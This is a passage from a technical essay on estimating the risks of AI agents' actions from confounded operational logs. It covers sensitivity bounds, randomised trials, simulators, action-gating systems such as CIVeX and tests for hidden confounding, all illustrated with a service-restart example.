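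Computing these bounds exactly is practical only when there are few possible states, and the tests used a two-state random walk and a three-by-three grid. Kallus and Zhou also provide a faster method that improves a candidate solution step by step. This method can miss the true worst case and so give a range that is too narrow, which is dangerous in a safety analysis.

### The robust Bellman equation

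Bruns-Smith and Zhou made the calculation practical for large problems by bounding one step at a time. Their method changes the ordinary equation for a value function, in which the value of an action is the average of what follows it. For costs, write Y for the cost at this step plus the estimated cost from the next state onwards. The worst-case cost is then

Q(s, a) = α × (average of Y) + (1 − α) × (average of the worst 1/(1 + Λ) of Y)

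where α is the smallest allowed weight, π(a | s) + (1 − π(a | s))/Λ. The second average covers the outcomes beyond the quantile τ = Λ/(1 + Λ), with outcomes ordered from best to worst. Its share of the cases follows from the weights. In the worst case, the worst outcomes get the largest weight and all others get the smallest, and the weights can average 1 only if the first group makes up 1/(1 + Λ) of the cases.

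At Λ = 2, the tail is the worst third of the 500 restarts. All 24.5 failures fall within it, so its failure rate is 14.7%. The formula gives 0.75 × 4.9% + 0.25 × 14.7%, or 7.4%, as before. With several steps, the learner works backwards from the last, using each step's worst-case value to calculate the one before it. This adds two regressions to a standard algorithm, one for the operators' propensities and one for the quantile. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) adapts a deep learning method to confounded logs.

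With two actions, the worst cases for both can occur in the same world, so the bounds are as tight as the assumptions allow. With more than two, the worst cases may not all be possible together, so the bounds, though still valid, may be wider than necessary.

An error in the quantile can ruin the result, because it carries over from each step to the one before. Bruns-Smith and Zhou therefore add a correction that makes the estimate much less sensitive to small errors in the quantile. In a simulation with 25 recorded features, a horizon of four steps and Λ = 15, the correction reduced the mean squared error of the worst-case value from 433 to 2.7. It also reduced how often the learner chose a wrong action, meaning one that differs from the true worst-case solution, from 8.2% to 0.004%. The simulation tested whether the algorithm solves the equation, and Bruns-Smith and Zhou explicitly leave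 the usefulness of the sensitivity model to other research.

### Hidden facts with memory

Both of these methods require the hidden facts to be memoryless. Kallus and Zhou explain that if past actions could influence the confounders, and operators could respond to them in any way, an analyst might have to be "exponentially conservative". At Λ = 2, with the engineers' 50% restart rate, a single step can have a weight of at most 1.5, so a ten-step history can have a weight of at most 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

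Memorylessness also means that a policy that looks only at recorded facts faces an ordinary decision problem, in which the recorded state includes everything relevant from the past. If fragility persists, that is no longer true, and the estimate can be wrong even with Λ = 1. In the earlier example, an agent restarts the same service three times after engineers had chosen by coin flip. With Λ = 1, the range is a single value, the 49.8% chance of failure that a model gets by treating the attempts as independent, so it excludes the true chance of 40.7%. Kausik and colleagues extend their result about fitted Q-evaluation to any method whose lower bound on a policy's value is below the fitted estimate, so the error of such a method can also grow in proportion to the number of steps. A larger Λ might happen to cover the error, but Λ measures what operators knew and has no fixed relation to how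 long a fact lasts.

The step-by-step approach lets the worst case differ from one step to the next, even when the system's behaviour is constant. For memoryless confounders, Kausik and colleagues instead search for one worst-case set of transition probabilities and apply it at every step. This optimisation problem is harder, but they prove that the resulting lower bound on a policy's value is at least as tight, and it was tighter in some of their gridworld tests.

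### The sepsis application

Bruns-Smith and Zhou also applied their method to records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The right doses change over time, and clinicians disagree about them. The records come from MIMIC-III, a public critical-care database that includes detailed patient measurements but leaves out some of what the doctors knew.

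The data covered 72 hours for each patient. Each step had 25 possible actions, defined by the amounts of fluid and vasopressor. The recorded state included age, blood pressure, heart rate, blood counts and oxygen levels. A policy scored +1 if the patient left the hospital, −1 if the patient died, and 0 otherwise. Bruns-Smith and Zhou fitted an ordinary policy and robust ones over up to 11 steps.

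Without an allowance for confounding, the best policy's estimated value was strongly positive for most patients, including those at the 10th percentile. With Λ = 2, which Bruns-Smith and Zhou regard as modest confounding, its worst-case average was slightly negative, and about 1,600 starting states had a worst-case value of −1 or lower, where −1 is the score for death. A policy trained to do well in the worst case still had a positive average, with about 1,000 starting states at or below −1.

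The recommended treatments also changed as Λ rose from 1 to 2.5. The robust policy left many more patients untreated, gave fluids alone to far fewer, and gave both fluids and vasopressors to more than ten times as many. At Λ = 3, worst-case values were mostly negative. Bruns-Smith and Zhou conclude that evaluations based on this dataset are highly sensitive to unrecorded variables.

This is good evidence against trusting the ordinary policy's score, but much weaker evidence about how to treat sepsis, and Bruns-Smith and Zhou say that they did not intend a medical analysis. No one knows the true value of either policy, so the study can't show that the robust one would save more patients. The changes in treatment may also be due more to how the worst case is calculated than to what helps patients. At Λ = 2, the largest weight is 1.1 for an action that doctors chose 90% of the time, but 1.99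 for one they chose 1% of the time, so the worst case penalises rare actions more heavily. That could explain part of the shift towards no treatment, which was common in the records, but probably not the increase in combined treatment.

Two of the method's assumptions are also doubtful in this setting. A patient's unrecorded illnesses usually last from one step to the next, so the hidden facts are unlikely to be memoryless. The values below −1 also suggest errors in the fitted models, because a patient can die only once and no real policy could score that low. Other sepsis studies offer less independent support than their number suggests. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) points out that this line of research has consistently used the same data and problem definition, with treatment divided into four-hour steps.

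### Who chooses Λ?

A fair criticism of sensitivity analysis is that it depends on a number, Λ, that nobody can measure. The log doesn't determine Λ, because worlds with different values of Λ can produce the same log. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) leaves the choice to policymakers' prior beliefs, but a company that wants its agent approved has an incentive to assume a small Λ.

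Analysts often choose Λ by calibrating it against recorded variables. In a clinical dataset that Bruns-Smith and Zhou use as an example, smoking changes the odds of treatment by a factor of 1.5. An analyst who doubts that any unrecorded fact has twice the explanatory power of smoking could then set Λ at 3. Readers can dispute that specific claim, but "twice" is ambiguous, because two separate facts, each as strong as smoking, would multiply the odds by 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, rather than 3.

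The restart log shows how calibration can go wrong. Suppose it records the time of day, and engineers restart 60% of services at night and 40% during the day. Relative to the overall rate, time of day changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. A team that follows the smoking example would choose Λ = 3, get an upper bound of 9.8% and approve the restart, whose true risk is 20.5%. Time of day is a misleading benchmark because the log omits the most important thing the engineers know. Recorded variables are often just easy to record, and there is no general reason to expect hidden ones to be weaker.

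Asking the operators would probably work better than calibrating against the time of day, because their answers use information about the hidden fact. An engineer may not remember which of last year's services were fragile, but may be able to say how often they would restart a service they knew to be fragile. An answer of "about one time in ten", combined with an overall restart rate of one half, implies a Λ of 9. Such answers are rough, and people may describe how they ought to act instead of how they do.

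A more basic problem is that any finite limit on Λ assumes operators sometimes took the dangerous action in the dangerous cases, which good operators avoid. If the engineers never restarted a fragile service, the odds of restarting one would be zero, and no finite Λ would be large enough. The log would show a restart risk of 1%, and the marginal sensitivity model would give an upper bound of 5% at Λ = 9, but only the assumption-free bounds of 0.5% to 50.5% would be valid.

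For these reasons, it seems better to publish results for many values of Λ, along with the value at which the verdict changes, than to defend one choice. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* describes a related check, which finds how large Λ must be before the resulting bounds are more conservative than a set of reference bounds. If the assumption-free bounds are the reference, the upper bound on the restart risk at Λ = 19 is 49%, already close to the maximum of 52.45%, so the model adds very little for anyone who can't rule out a Λ that large.

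### Ranges that grow with the horizon

Even with a well-chosen Λ, the range may be too wide to be useful if the agent takes many actions. Kausik and colleagues use two environments with identical logs to show that when Λ is 1 + ε, for a small ε, an error proportional to εH is unavoidable over H steps, even if the hidden facts are memoryless. Their guarantees for the existing methods allow an error proportional to εH². Ten times as many steps would therefore raise the unavoidable error tenfold and the guaranteed limit a hundredfold.

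Bruns-Smith and Zhou derive a limit on how much robustness to confounding can lower a policy's estimated value, for a simple system in which each state is a multiple θ of the previous one, plus noise. How fast the limit grows with the number of steps depends on whether the system corrects itself. If |θ| is below 1, disturbances die out and the growth is linear; at 1 it is quadratic, and above 1 it is exponential. The strength of the confounding, Λ, matters less, since the limit grows only with its logarithm. An agent that adjusts the capacity of a stable service could therefore get useful bounds over a fairly long run, but one whose early mistakes compound might not. The result covers only this linear system, and Bruns-Smith and Zhou leave open how far it generalises.

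The restart example suggests shortening the horizon. If a person reviews the service after every restart, the agent needs a bound on the risk of one action instead of a chain of ten. The review also adds an observation, which may reveal some of what was hidden.

### Sharper bounds and better experiments

Recent research has tried to remove the width that comes from poor estimation, leaving only what comes from the confounding itself. One goal is for the unavoidable estimation errors to make the bounds too cautious instead of too optimistic. The tail average in the robust equation allows this, because it can also be written as

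z + (1 + Λ) × E[max(Y − z, 0)]

where z is the cut-off where the tail begins. The correct cut-off gives the lowest value of this expression. A wrong one can only raise the upper bound on risk, and a small mistake hardly changes it. For the restart log at Λ = 9, the correct cut-off of 0 gives an upper bound of 24.5%, while a mistaken cut-off of 0.2 gives 29.0%.

*Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (2026) extends results of this kind to survival outcomes, which measure the time until an event. These are harder because some cases are censored, meaning that observation ends before the event happens. An operations team would face this if it measured how long services ran after a restart but retired some before they failed. The bounds are sharp if the analyst correctly estimates both the quantile and the censoring. If the quantile is wrong but a later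 regression correctly averages the adjusted outcomes, the bounds are still valid but may be wider. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) covers choosing policies as well as bounding their outcomes.

No statistical improvement can take the restart range at Λ = 9 below 24.5%, because that uncertainty is about what the engineers knew. Narrowing it requires a stronger assumption or new data. Even a wide range can make collecting new data more efficient. Bruns-Smith and Zhou tested this with a learner that explores by trying actions whose value might still be high. At first it knows almost nothing, so almost every action qualifies. Their version also calculates an upper bound on each action's value from the confounded log and uses that bound when it is lower than the learner's own, so it spends less time on actions that the log has already shown to be poor.

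The simulations had four possible actions and four steps per episode, with confounding set so that the smallest valid Λ was 3. After 250 episodes, the learner that used the bounds had lost less than half as much reward, relative to the best policy, as a learner that started without the log. A third learner treated the confounded log as its own experience. It lost more than ten times as much as the learner without the log, because the log had made it confident in the wrong action and it needed many new episodes to correct the mistake.

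## The case for randomised trials and simulators

Bounds stay wide because logs don't record what the operators knew. A team can make that knowledge irrelevant by flipping a coin to decide each restart, so that the failure rate among the restarts estimates the true risk. The team then doesn't need to find a proxy for fragility or bound its influence. A trial randomises the decision itself, whereas a random rota of duty leads randomises only who makes it. On this view, risk estimates are trustworthy only if restarts are assigned independently of the hidden facts, and logs are useful mainly for reducing the noise in a small trial.

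### What a trial of restarts costs

Suppose a team takes the next 200 alerts and restarts the service in a random half of them. It should expect 20.5 failures among the 100 restarts and 7.5 among the 100 services left alone, a difference of 13 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.205 × 0.795 / 100 + 0.075 × 0.925 / 100) = 0.048

or 4.8 points. A trial of this size would find a statistically significant difference about three times in four, while the original log, with five times as many cases, pointed the wrong way.

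The trial causes about 13 more failures than leaving all 200 services alone. If the team would otherwise use an agent that follows the log and restarts everything, the trial prevents that many failures within the next 100 alerts. But reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 2,300 cases per arm and cause about 300 extra failures.

A simple trial also doesn't record which services are fragile. An agent that learned from it would leave every service alone, which would lead to 75 failures per 1,000 alerts, slightly more than the engineers' 72. In a better design, experimenters ask the engineer on call what they would do, record the answer, and only then flip a coin to decide whether to restart the service. Among services that the engineers would have restarted, the failure rate is 4.9% with a restart and 5.5% without one. Among the others, it is 36.1% with a restart and 9.5% without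 one. The engineer's answer serves as a sign of fragility, and the trial measures the risks of restarting and of not restarting for each answer.

### Using the log to reduce noise

Simply adding the 1,000 logged cases to the 200 trial cases would misleadingly make restarting look safer again. The pooled failure rates are 7.5% for restarts and 9.2% for services left alone.

Jung and Yang (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation*, use the log only to make predictions, which the trial then corrects. They give each trial case the score

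q(x, 1) − q(x, 0) + (A / e) × (Y − q(x, 1)) − ((1 − A) / (1 − e)) × (Y − q(x, 0))

Here x stands for the recorded facts, A is 1 if the coin flip selected the action and 0 if not, Y is the outcome, and e is the known probability that A is 1. The function q predicts the outcome with and without the action, and it may be learned from a confounded log. The first two terms are the predicted effect, and the other two correct it using the prediction errors in the trial.

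In the restart example, the failure rates predicted from the log are 4.9% with a restart and 9.5% without, an effect of −4.6 points. In the trial, restarted services fail 15.6 points more often than predicted, and services left alone fail 2 points less often. The average score is therefore −4.6 + 15.6 + 2.0 = 13 points, which is the true effect. The log's bias cancels, whatever its size. If the log helps to predict which services will fail, the errors vary less and the estimate is more precise.

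The full method blends predictions from the trial and the log, then adds a second correction that uses the log's recorded features. Across 45 simulated settings, with 15,000 logged cases and 300 to 3,000 trial cases, its mean squared error was 0.40 to 1.00 times that of the trial alone. The error from naive pooling was 8.6 to 184 times that of the trial alone. With 300 trial cases, the full method's ratio was 0.45 to 0.60, about the same improvement as making the trial 1.7 to 2.2 times as large. With 3,000 trial cases, the ratio was 0.77 to 1.00, because a larger trial can make good predictions without the log.

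This helps a team whose randomised restarts cause failures, because the team needs fewer of them. But the log has to contain features that predict failure. If the log covers a different mix of services from the trial, the second correction can also introduce bias unless the team reweights the log accurately.

### A log, a small experiment and a simulator

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, add a simulator to the trial and the log. They consider a setting where users choose which language model to use. A reader who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and also rate its summaries highly, so a comparison of logged ratings favours that model. A small experiment assigns models at random and collects ratings. The simulator generates a new output from any model on a stored context, such as an article.

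Let x be the context, a the model, M its output and Y the rating. Write r*(x, m) for the average rating in the experiment of output m in context x. Theorem 1 states that the true value of model a in context x is

q(x, a) = E[r*(x, M)], with M drawn from the simulator for x and a

The proof has four steps:

1. The experiment assigns models at random (assumption A1), and once we know the context and the model, the output carries no information about the user's hidden traits (A4). Those traits are therefore unrelated to the model and output together, so self-selection can't distort r*.
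2. People judge a given output the same way in the log, in the experiment and in later use (A3), so r* still applies when a developer imposes a model on everyone.
3. The simulator produces each output as often as the real model would, and the experiment contains outputs of the same kinds (A2). Averaging r* over simulated outputs gives the model's value in that context.
4. The experiment's contexts are typical of those in which the model will run (A5), so averaging over them gives the model's overall value.

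The log appears nowhere in the proof. It can only make the estimate of r* more precise.

Suppose one version of an agent proposes a restart for 60% of alerts and another for 20%, and neither can tell which services are fragile. A team can find these percentages by rerunning both versions on stored alerts, without touching a service. If the team estimates from an experiment that the risk of failure is 20.5% with a restart and 7.5% without one, the first version's failure rate is 0.6 × 20.5% + 0.4 × 7.5% = 15.3%, and the second's is 10.1%. For a version that took part in the experiment, the team could also get a correct estimate by averaging that version's own randomised outcomes, but a simulator can use every outcome in the experiment to estimate the failure rates of both versions.

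### Six ways to use the log

Jin and Syrgkanis compare six methods of estimating r*. One of them, CVCI, comes from *Cross-Validated Causal Inference* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The first test used 48 difficult news articles, 20 summarisation systems and ratings by a language model. Each method recommended a system for each article, and its regret was how far that system's score fell below the best system's. The last column gives the percentage by which a method's regret exceeded that of the best method in each setting, averaged over 48 settings.

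| Method | Role of the log | Role of the experiment | Excess regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment only | None | Fits the ratings | 8.8% |
| Log only | Fits the ratings | None | 7.9% |
| Representation | Supplies a compact description of outputs | Fits the ratings to that description | 77.6% |
| Grounded | Gives a first prediction | Learns a correction | 7.9% |
| CVCI | Adds its ratings to the experiment's | Sets the weight of the logged ratings | 4.8% |
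| CVCI-Residual | Gives a first prediction and helps to correct it | Sets the weight and strength of the correction | 24.0% |

With 2,000 logged ratings and only 20 randomised ones, CVCI had a regret of 0.0128, compared with 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 randomised ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121. These gaps are small, and chance alone can move the figures by about as much. The experiment-only method ignores the log, yet its regret with 20 randomised ratings was 0.0140 instead of 0.0170 in the runs with a larger log.

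The second test used real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, with 2,000 logged and 100 randomised scores. The score combined whether a patch fixed the issue with measures of its size, locality and focus. When the score ignored whether the fix worked, the representation method was best, by 0.0039. When fixing the issue had full weight, the representation method trailed the better of CVCI and the log-only method by 0.0415. It built its compact description from patch statistics, which explained 35% of the variation in the first score but only 8% in the second. A safety model could do worse for the same reason if its compact description of past incidents omits whatever separates a harmless restart from a dangerous one.

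Neither test shows that an experiment is necessary in practice. Jin and Syrgkanis created both the log and the experiment by resampling the same stored outputs. The log-only method had the second-best average rank for summarisation, so their artificial confounding did little to worsen its recommendations. They advise confirming any deployment decision with a live randomised trial.

Rerunning models also solves the problem of poor coverage, which arises when the old model rarely gave the answers a new model typically gives. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, compared five policies on 4,961 prompts. Importance sampling, which reweights logged answers, ranked only 38% of policy pairs correctly, and 47% after they stabilised the weights. Generating new answers and scoring them with a cheap model, calibrated to a small sample of trusted ratings, ranked 94% correctly.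 They also tested whether the calibrated scores for each policy had an average error of zero on a few trusted ratings. This test flagged a deliberately unhelpful policy whose scores were 0.31 too high. The trusted ratings came from a stronger language model, so the results don't show that the scores agree with human judgments.

### Agents that act over many rounds

Assumption A4 limits Theorem 1 to models that answer once. Jin and Syrgkanis note that the assumption generally fails in repeated or multi-round interactions. An agent's later actions depend on how the user or system responded to its earlier ones, and those responses can carry information about the hidden facts.

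Suppose a trial randomly assigns alerts to two versions of an agent. The hasty version always restarts the service. The careful version first runs a health check, which is right for 80% of fragile services and 80% of the others, and restarts only the services that pass. The hasty version's restarts fail 20.5% of the time and the careful version's 8.8%. A scoring model that uses only the original alert and the final action would give every restart the pooled failure rate of 16.6%, which is too low for the hasty version and almost twice the correct rate for the careful one. Although the trial assigned the versions at random, the health check made the careful version's decision to restart depend on whether the service was fragile.

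Averaging each version's own outcomes would still give the correct totals, because that calculation doesn't use A4, so only the shortcut through the simulator fails. Adding the result of the check to the context would repair the scores, but the simulator would then have to predict what the check will find. After several commands, it would have to predict how a service would respond to a sequence of commands that nobody has run. The simulator only reruns a language model that the developer already has in the one-round case, but for a long task it must also imitate the production service and its hidden facts.

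### Requiring evidence before each action

*CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) describes a program that checks an agent's actions before they run and can require an experiment. The program starts from a causal graph that somebody has committed to in advance. If the graph and the data determine the action's effect, the program returns "execute" when the effect is reliably good and the cost is acceptable, and "reject" otherwise. If they don't, it returns "experiment" when the action is low-cost and reversible, and "abstain" otherwise.

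An "execute" verdict comes with a causal certificate that contains the graph, the assumptions, the argument that identifies the effect, the estimate, a lower confidence bound, a fingerprint of the data and a limit on the potential harm. An auditor can use the certificate to replay the decision.

In Rovai's example, an agent proposes to add an index to a database table to speed up queries. Query volume and write volume influence both the decision to add an index and the time saved. The graph includes both variables and has no hidden common cause, so back-door adjustment identifies the effect. The estimated saving is 3.10 milliseconds, with a lower bound of 2.85, and the cost of 0.05 is below the limit of 0.5. CIVeX therefore issues a certificate and the agent adds the index. If the graph had included a hidden common cause, the verdict would have been "experiment" or "abstain", even with the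 same data.

The benchmark has 1,890 simulated cases of six kinds, including service restarts. In 840 of them, Rovai made the hidden confounder strong enough to reverse the apparent effect of the action. CIVeX had no false executions (harmful actions that it ran) in these 840 cases, while a gate that followed the logged association had a rate of 28.3%. Claude Opus 4.7, which received the same graph and a summary of the data, also had none in the subset on which Rovai tested it. However, it correctly executed 20.0% of cases, compared with 39.4% for CIVeX.

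In the strongly confounded cases, CIVeX was useful only because of its experiments. When Rovai disabled them, the program refused every action and scored the same as a rule that always abstains. Caution also made CIVeX less accurate when confounding was moderate. It made the right decision in 79.9% of those 1,050 cases, while the gate that followed the log was right in all of them.

The experiments were idealised because the simulation supplied a dataset with randomly assigned actions whenever CIVeX requested one, without realistically accounting for the time and resources needed to collect it. An agent facing a memory alert can't wait for 200 randomised restarts, so a real team would have to run its trials before the decision arises.

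The guarantee also depends on a correct graph. If the graph is right and the confidence bound is valid, the probability of executing a harmful action is at most 5%. But if a team omits fragility from the graph for restarts, the original log gives an apparent benefit of 4.6 points with a lower bound of about 1.9, and CIVeX certifies the restart. Rovai did not test the dangerous mistake, which is leaving out a hidden confounder that exists. Rovai's only tests of wrong graphs marked recorded confounders as hidden, which makes the program more cautious.

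The number of independent cases in a benchmark also limits how low a failure rate it can establish. By the "rule of three", no failures in n independent cases gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, or 0.16% for all 1,890 cases. However, the cases came from only seven random seeds, and treating each seed as one observation raises the bound to 42.9%. Rovai recommends the larger figure for generalising. CIVeX was also tested on real logs from an online fashion shop that had shown some of its recommendations at random. It made no false executions there, while half the executions of a rule that followed logged click rates were false. Only 48 products had enough data for this test.

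### Making experiments tolerable

A team can start with actions that it can undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort 536 tools for AI agents into five classes, from read-only tools to those whose effects nobody can reverse. Of the 203 tools that are not read-only, 115 are classed as irreversible. These labels are drafts, and Sufi's AI-assisted review agreed with only half of a sample, mostly placing the others in a higher class.

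Undoing an action can cause new damage. In one test, restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's edit but erased changes that someone else had made since. Disclosure is harder to undo, because anyone who read a message still knows what it said after it is deleted.

Several systems limit agents to what they can reverse. *POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, which groups repairs into small transactions that an undo agent can roll back. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a system for responding to security incidents, lets its agent run only reversible measures without human approval. It also tries each containment command first in a sandbox that copies the network. *Learning to Undo* (2025) reports more than 99% fewer catastrophic failures with rollback in two simple test environments. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, and mechanisms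 that reverse effects outside the agent are even rarer.

A restart trial can move users to another machine first as a precaution, but the result then applies only if the agent will also move users before it restarts a machine in use.

A trial can do less harm by randomising only the cases in which the engineers are unsure. Suppose they exclude the 90% of fragile services that look too dangerous. The remaining pool contains 500 robust services and 50 fragile ones, so the trial finds a risk of 4.5% for restarts and 5.5% for leaving services alone. Both figures are correct for that pool, and the trial causes no extra failures on average. But an agent that applied the 4.5% to every service would make the same mistake as one that learned from the log. The trial's results are therefore safe to use only if the same engineers keep screening out the dangerous cases.

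A team can also randomise a smaller share of all cases instead of choosing easier ones. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021) studies how to do this while keeping the average reward at or above a fixed fraction of the current policy's. Suppose the current policy takes three actions 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, and the fraction is 80%. The common approach of mixing in uniformly random choices gives probabilities of 20.5%, 31.5% and 48%. Zhu and Kveton's method first keeps 80% of each original probability, which is 8%, 24% and 48%. It then distributes the remaining 20% by always raising the lowest probability, which gives 26%, 26% and 48%. The rarest action gets about a quarter more data than under uniform mixing, with the same floor on reward. *SaVeR* (2024) extends safe data collection to sequences of decisions.

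Randomising a smaller share of alerts spreads the harm over time but doesn't reduce the total harm from collecting the same number of restarts. If the team restarts a random 10% of services and leaves the rest alone, the average failure rate rises only from 7.5% to 8.8%. But collecting 100 restarts takes 1,000 alerts, and those restarts still cause 13 extra failures. Keeping average performance above a floor also doesn't rule out a single disaster.

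Better targeting can reduce the number of cases a trial needs. In a simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, found that 1,000 well-chosen observations were as informative about a new policy as 100,000 uniformly random ones. The well-chosen observations came from the ten recommendations with the highest estimated rewards, so the most informative recommendations were also those expected to serve users best. In safety trials, precision can instead require taking the riskier action more often, because its outcome often varies more. Measuring the 13-point difference as precisely as possible would require restarts in about 60% of the trial cases.

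### Harms that a trial cannot measure

The best objection to this approach is that it works least well for the most serious harms. Researchers cannot ethically publish a random half of a company's private files, or delete the only copy of a database, to measure the damage. CIVeX abstains when an action is irreversible and its effects are unknown, which avoids the harm but leaves the risk unknown. Planting dangerous commands that never run can show whether human reviewers would catch them, but not what the commands would have done.

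Simulators avoid real damage, but their builders can include only facts they know about. A sandbox that copies a network's layout can predict that isolating the only name server will break other systems, because the layout is on record. But a copy of a fragile service may restart perfectly if it holds no customers' work in memory and no real clients reconnect to its database. The sandbox would then lack the same fact as the log, often for the same reason, and the fragile service would look like a robust one, with a restart risk of 1%.

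Most teams could not run a randomised trial large enough to measure the risk of a rare disaster. To show with 95% confidence that an action causes a disaster in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, a team would need about 30,000 randomised cases with no disasters. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, a trial of that size would cause three disasters on average. A simulator could run that many cases overnight, but it would count only disasters whose causes its builders had included.

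A team can instead randomise restarts and measure a warning sign that is more common than the disaster, such as how many clients fail to reconnect afterwards. The trial would need far fewer cases to show whether restarts make the sign more frequent. To estimate the risk of disaster from that result, the team also needs to know how often the sign leads to a disaster. If such disasters have rarely or never happened, that figure has to come from outside the trial.

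## Can hidden confounding be detected from the log?

Randomising dangerous actions is risky, so a team would first want to know whether its log is confounded. Researchers disagree about how far existing data can answer that. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) calls the assumption of no hidden confounding "famously untestable" without additional tools. *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2022) agrees that a single dataset cannot verify the assumption, but argues that logs from several places can reveal a violation. *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (Liu and Xie, 2025) compares the log with a randomised sample.

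### Checks that a confounded log passes

Developers usually test a model by hiding part of the data during training and seeing how well the model predicts it. A model trained on half of the restart log would predict that 4.9% of restarts fail, and this would match the other half, because the same engineers chose the restarts in both halves. The test shows that the model has learned the logged risk, but it gives no evidence about the true risk of 20.5%, because the hidden half also lacks the restarts that the engineers avoided.

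Off-policy evaluation, which uses data from one policy to estimate how another would perform, has its own checks. One compares how often each action appears in the log with the propensities, the probabilities with which the operators chose it. Another checks the importance weights, the new policy's probability of an action divided by the operators' propensity, which should average 1. To evaluate a policy that always restarts, an analyst of the restart log would estimate a propensity of 0.5 and give each of the 500 restarts a weight of 2 and every other case a weight of 0. The weights average 1, so the estimate passes this check, but the estimated risk is still 4.9%.

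Jeunen and London prove that this happens in general. If the analyst estimates the propensities from the log without the hidden facts, the expected weight is 1 for any new policy. The frequency check passes automatically, because the analyst calculated the propensities from the same frequencies.

Their simulation has two kinds of users and two items to recommend. The general item pleases 70% of each kind, while the niche item pleases all users of one kind and none of the other. The logging policy knows each user's kind and picks the worse item for that user with probability ε, but the log leaves out the kind. If the two kinds are equally common and ε is 5%, the general item is really 20 percentage points better. In the log it looks 25 points worse, because 95% of the users who received the niche item were the kind who like it. The checks don't detect this 45-point error in a log of two million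 samples. With this mix of users, the estimate favours the right item only if the logging policy errs more than 30% of the time. The example is artificial, so it doesn't show how large the bias is in real recommendation logs, but the proof about the weights doesn't depend on the example.

### Outcomes that the action cannot affect

A negative control outcome is one that the action cannot have caused but that the suspected hidden facts would influence. If it is still associated with the action, the association must come from something other than the action's effect.

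For the restart log, a team could use outages in the month before the alert. Suppose 30% of fragile services and 10% of robust ones had such an outage. Then 12% of the restarted services, which are mostly robust, had one, compared with 28% of those left alone. A restart can't cause an earlier outage, and the 16-point gap is more than six times its standard error, so the team has good reason to suspect that the engineers chose which services to restart based on something related to reliability.

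*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for a valid negative control: the action must not affect it, and it must share the sources of bias that affect the real outcome. The second condition can't be tested, and researchers seldom defend it. The paper cites a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Only 4.3% of them explained why they assumed a shared bias, and 43.5% didn't specify what kind of bias they were looking for.

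An alarm can therefore be false. If engineers avoid touching any service with a recent outage, the control will differ between the two groups even if past outages are unrelated to how restarts end. Selection into the log or errors in the outage records could also produce a difference.

A pass is harder to interpret. Suppose the outage rates were 12% for fragile services and 10% for robust ones. The gap between restarted and untouched services would then be only 1.6 points, with a standard error of 2, so the test would usually find nothing, even though the logged restart risk would be just as wrong as before. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, make the general point that a small bias in the control may accompany a large one in the outcome of interest, so even a study with high power to detect the first can miss the second. Opposite biases can also cancel. If the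 engineers preferred to restart busy services, and busy services had more outages, the control might show no gap.

The nightly scan in the proxy calculation is also a negative control, provided a restart doesn't change its result. It labels 26% of restarted services fragile, compared with 74% of those not restarted. Detecting the confounding from this gap doesn't require the second reading and further independence conditions that were needed to correct it.

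### Two engineers with different knowledge

If the log recorded every fact that influenced the engineers, different engineers' restarts would fail at the same rate in the same recorded state. A team can check this if the log records who made each decision.

Suppose each of the 1,000 alerts goes at random to either a veteran, who knows which services are fragile, or a newcomer, who doesn't and restarts half of the fragile services and half of the rest.

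| | Veteran | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Robust services restarted | 225 of 250 | 125 of 250 |
| Fragile services restarted | 25 of 250 | 125 of 250 |
| Failed restarts | 12.25 of 250 | 51.25 of 250 |
| Failure rate of restarts | 4.9% | 20.5% |
| Failure rate when left alone | 9.5% | 7.5% |

The restart rates differ by 15.6 points, with a standard error of 2.9. Both engineers restart half of their services, so the difference comes from which services they choose, not from how readily they restart.

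The comparison alone doesn't show which rate is correct. The newcomer's rate is correct, but only because the newcomer chose without knowing which services were fragile, and the log doesn't record that. The rates could also differ because the veteran moves users away before restarting a service, or because a manager sends the newcomer the worst services.

Two veterans with the same knowledge would both have a restart failure rate of 4.9%, so the test would not detect the confounding. The test can also miss confounding when operators have different habits. In the earlier log where two duty leads restarted the same 10% of fragile services, the cautious lead's restarts fail 5.3% of the time and the bold lead's 4.5%. It would take about 25,000 alerts for that gap to reach two standard errors. The test works best when operators differ in what they know about the dangerous cases, but a well-trained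 team tries to remove such differences.

### Comparing many teams

Comparing operators directly assumes that a restart has the same effect wherever they work. Karlsson and Krijthe relax this assumption by comparing many environments, such as hospitals, schools or companies. They take two cases from the same environment. If there is no hidden confounding, the action in the second case should not help predict the outcome of the first, given the recorded facts about both cases and the action in the first.

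Hidden confounding might be detectable by comparing logs from many companies. Suppose engineers at two companies follow the habits in the original restart log. At the first, 80% of services are fragile, so the engineers restart only 26% of services, and 13.0% of those restarts fail. At the second, 20% are fragile, so they restart 74% of services, and 2.1% of those restarts fail. Seeing one service restarted makes it more likely that the log comes from the second company, and therefore that another service's restart succeeded. With only two companies this could be coincidence, but the same pattern across hundreds would be hard to explain unless something unrecorded linked the choices to the outcomes.

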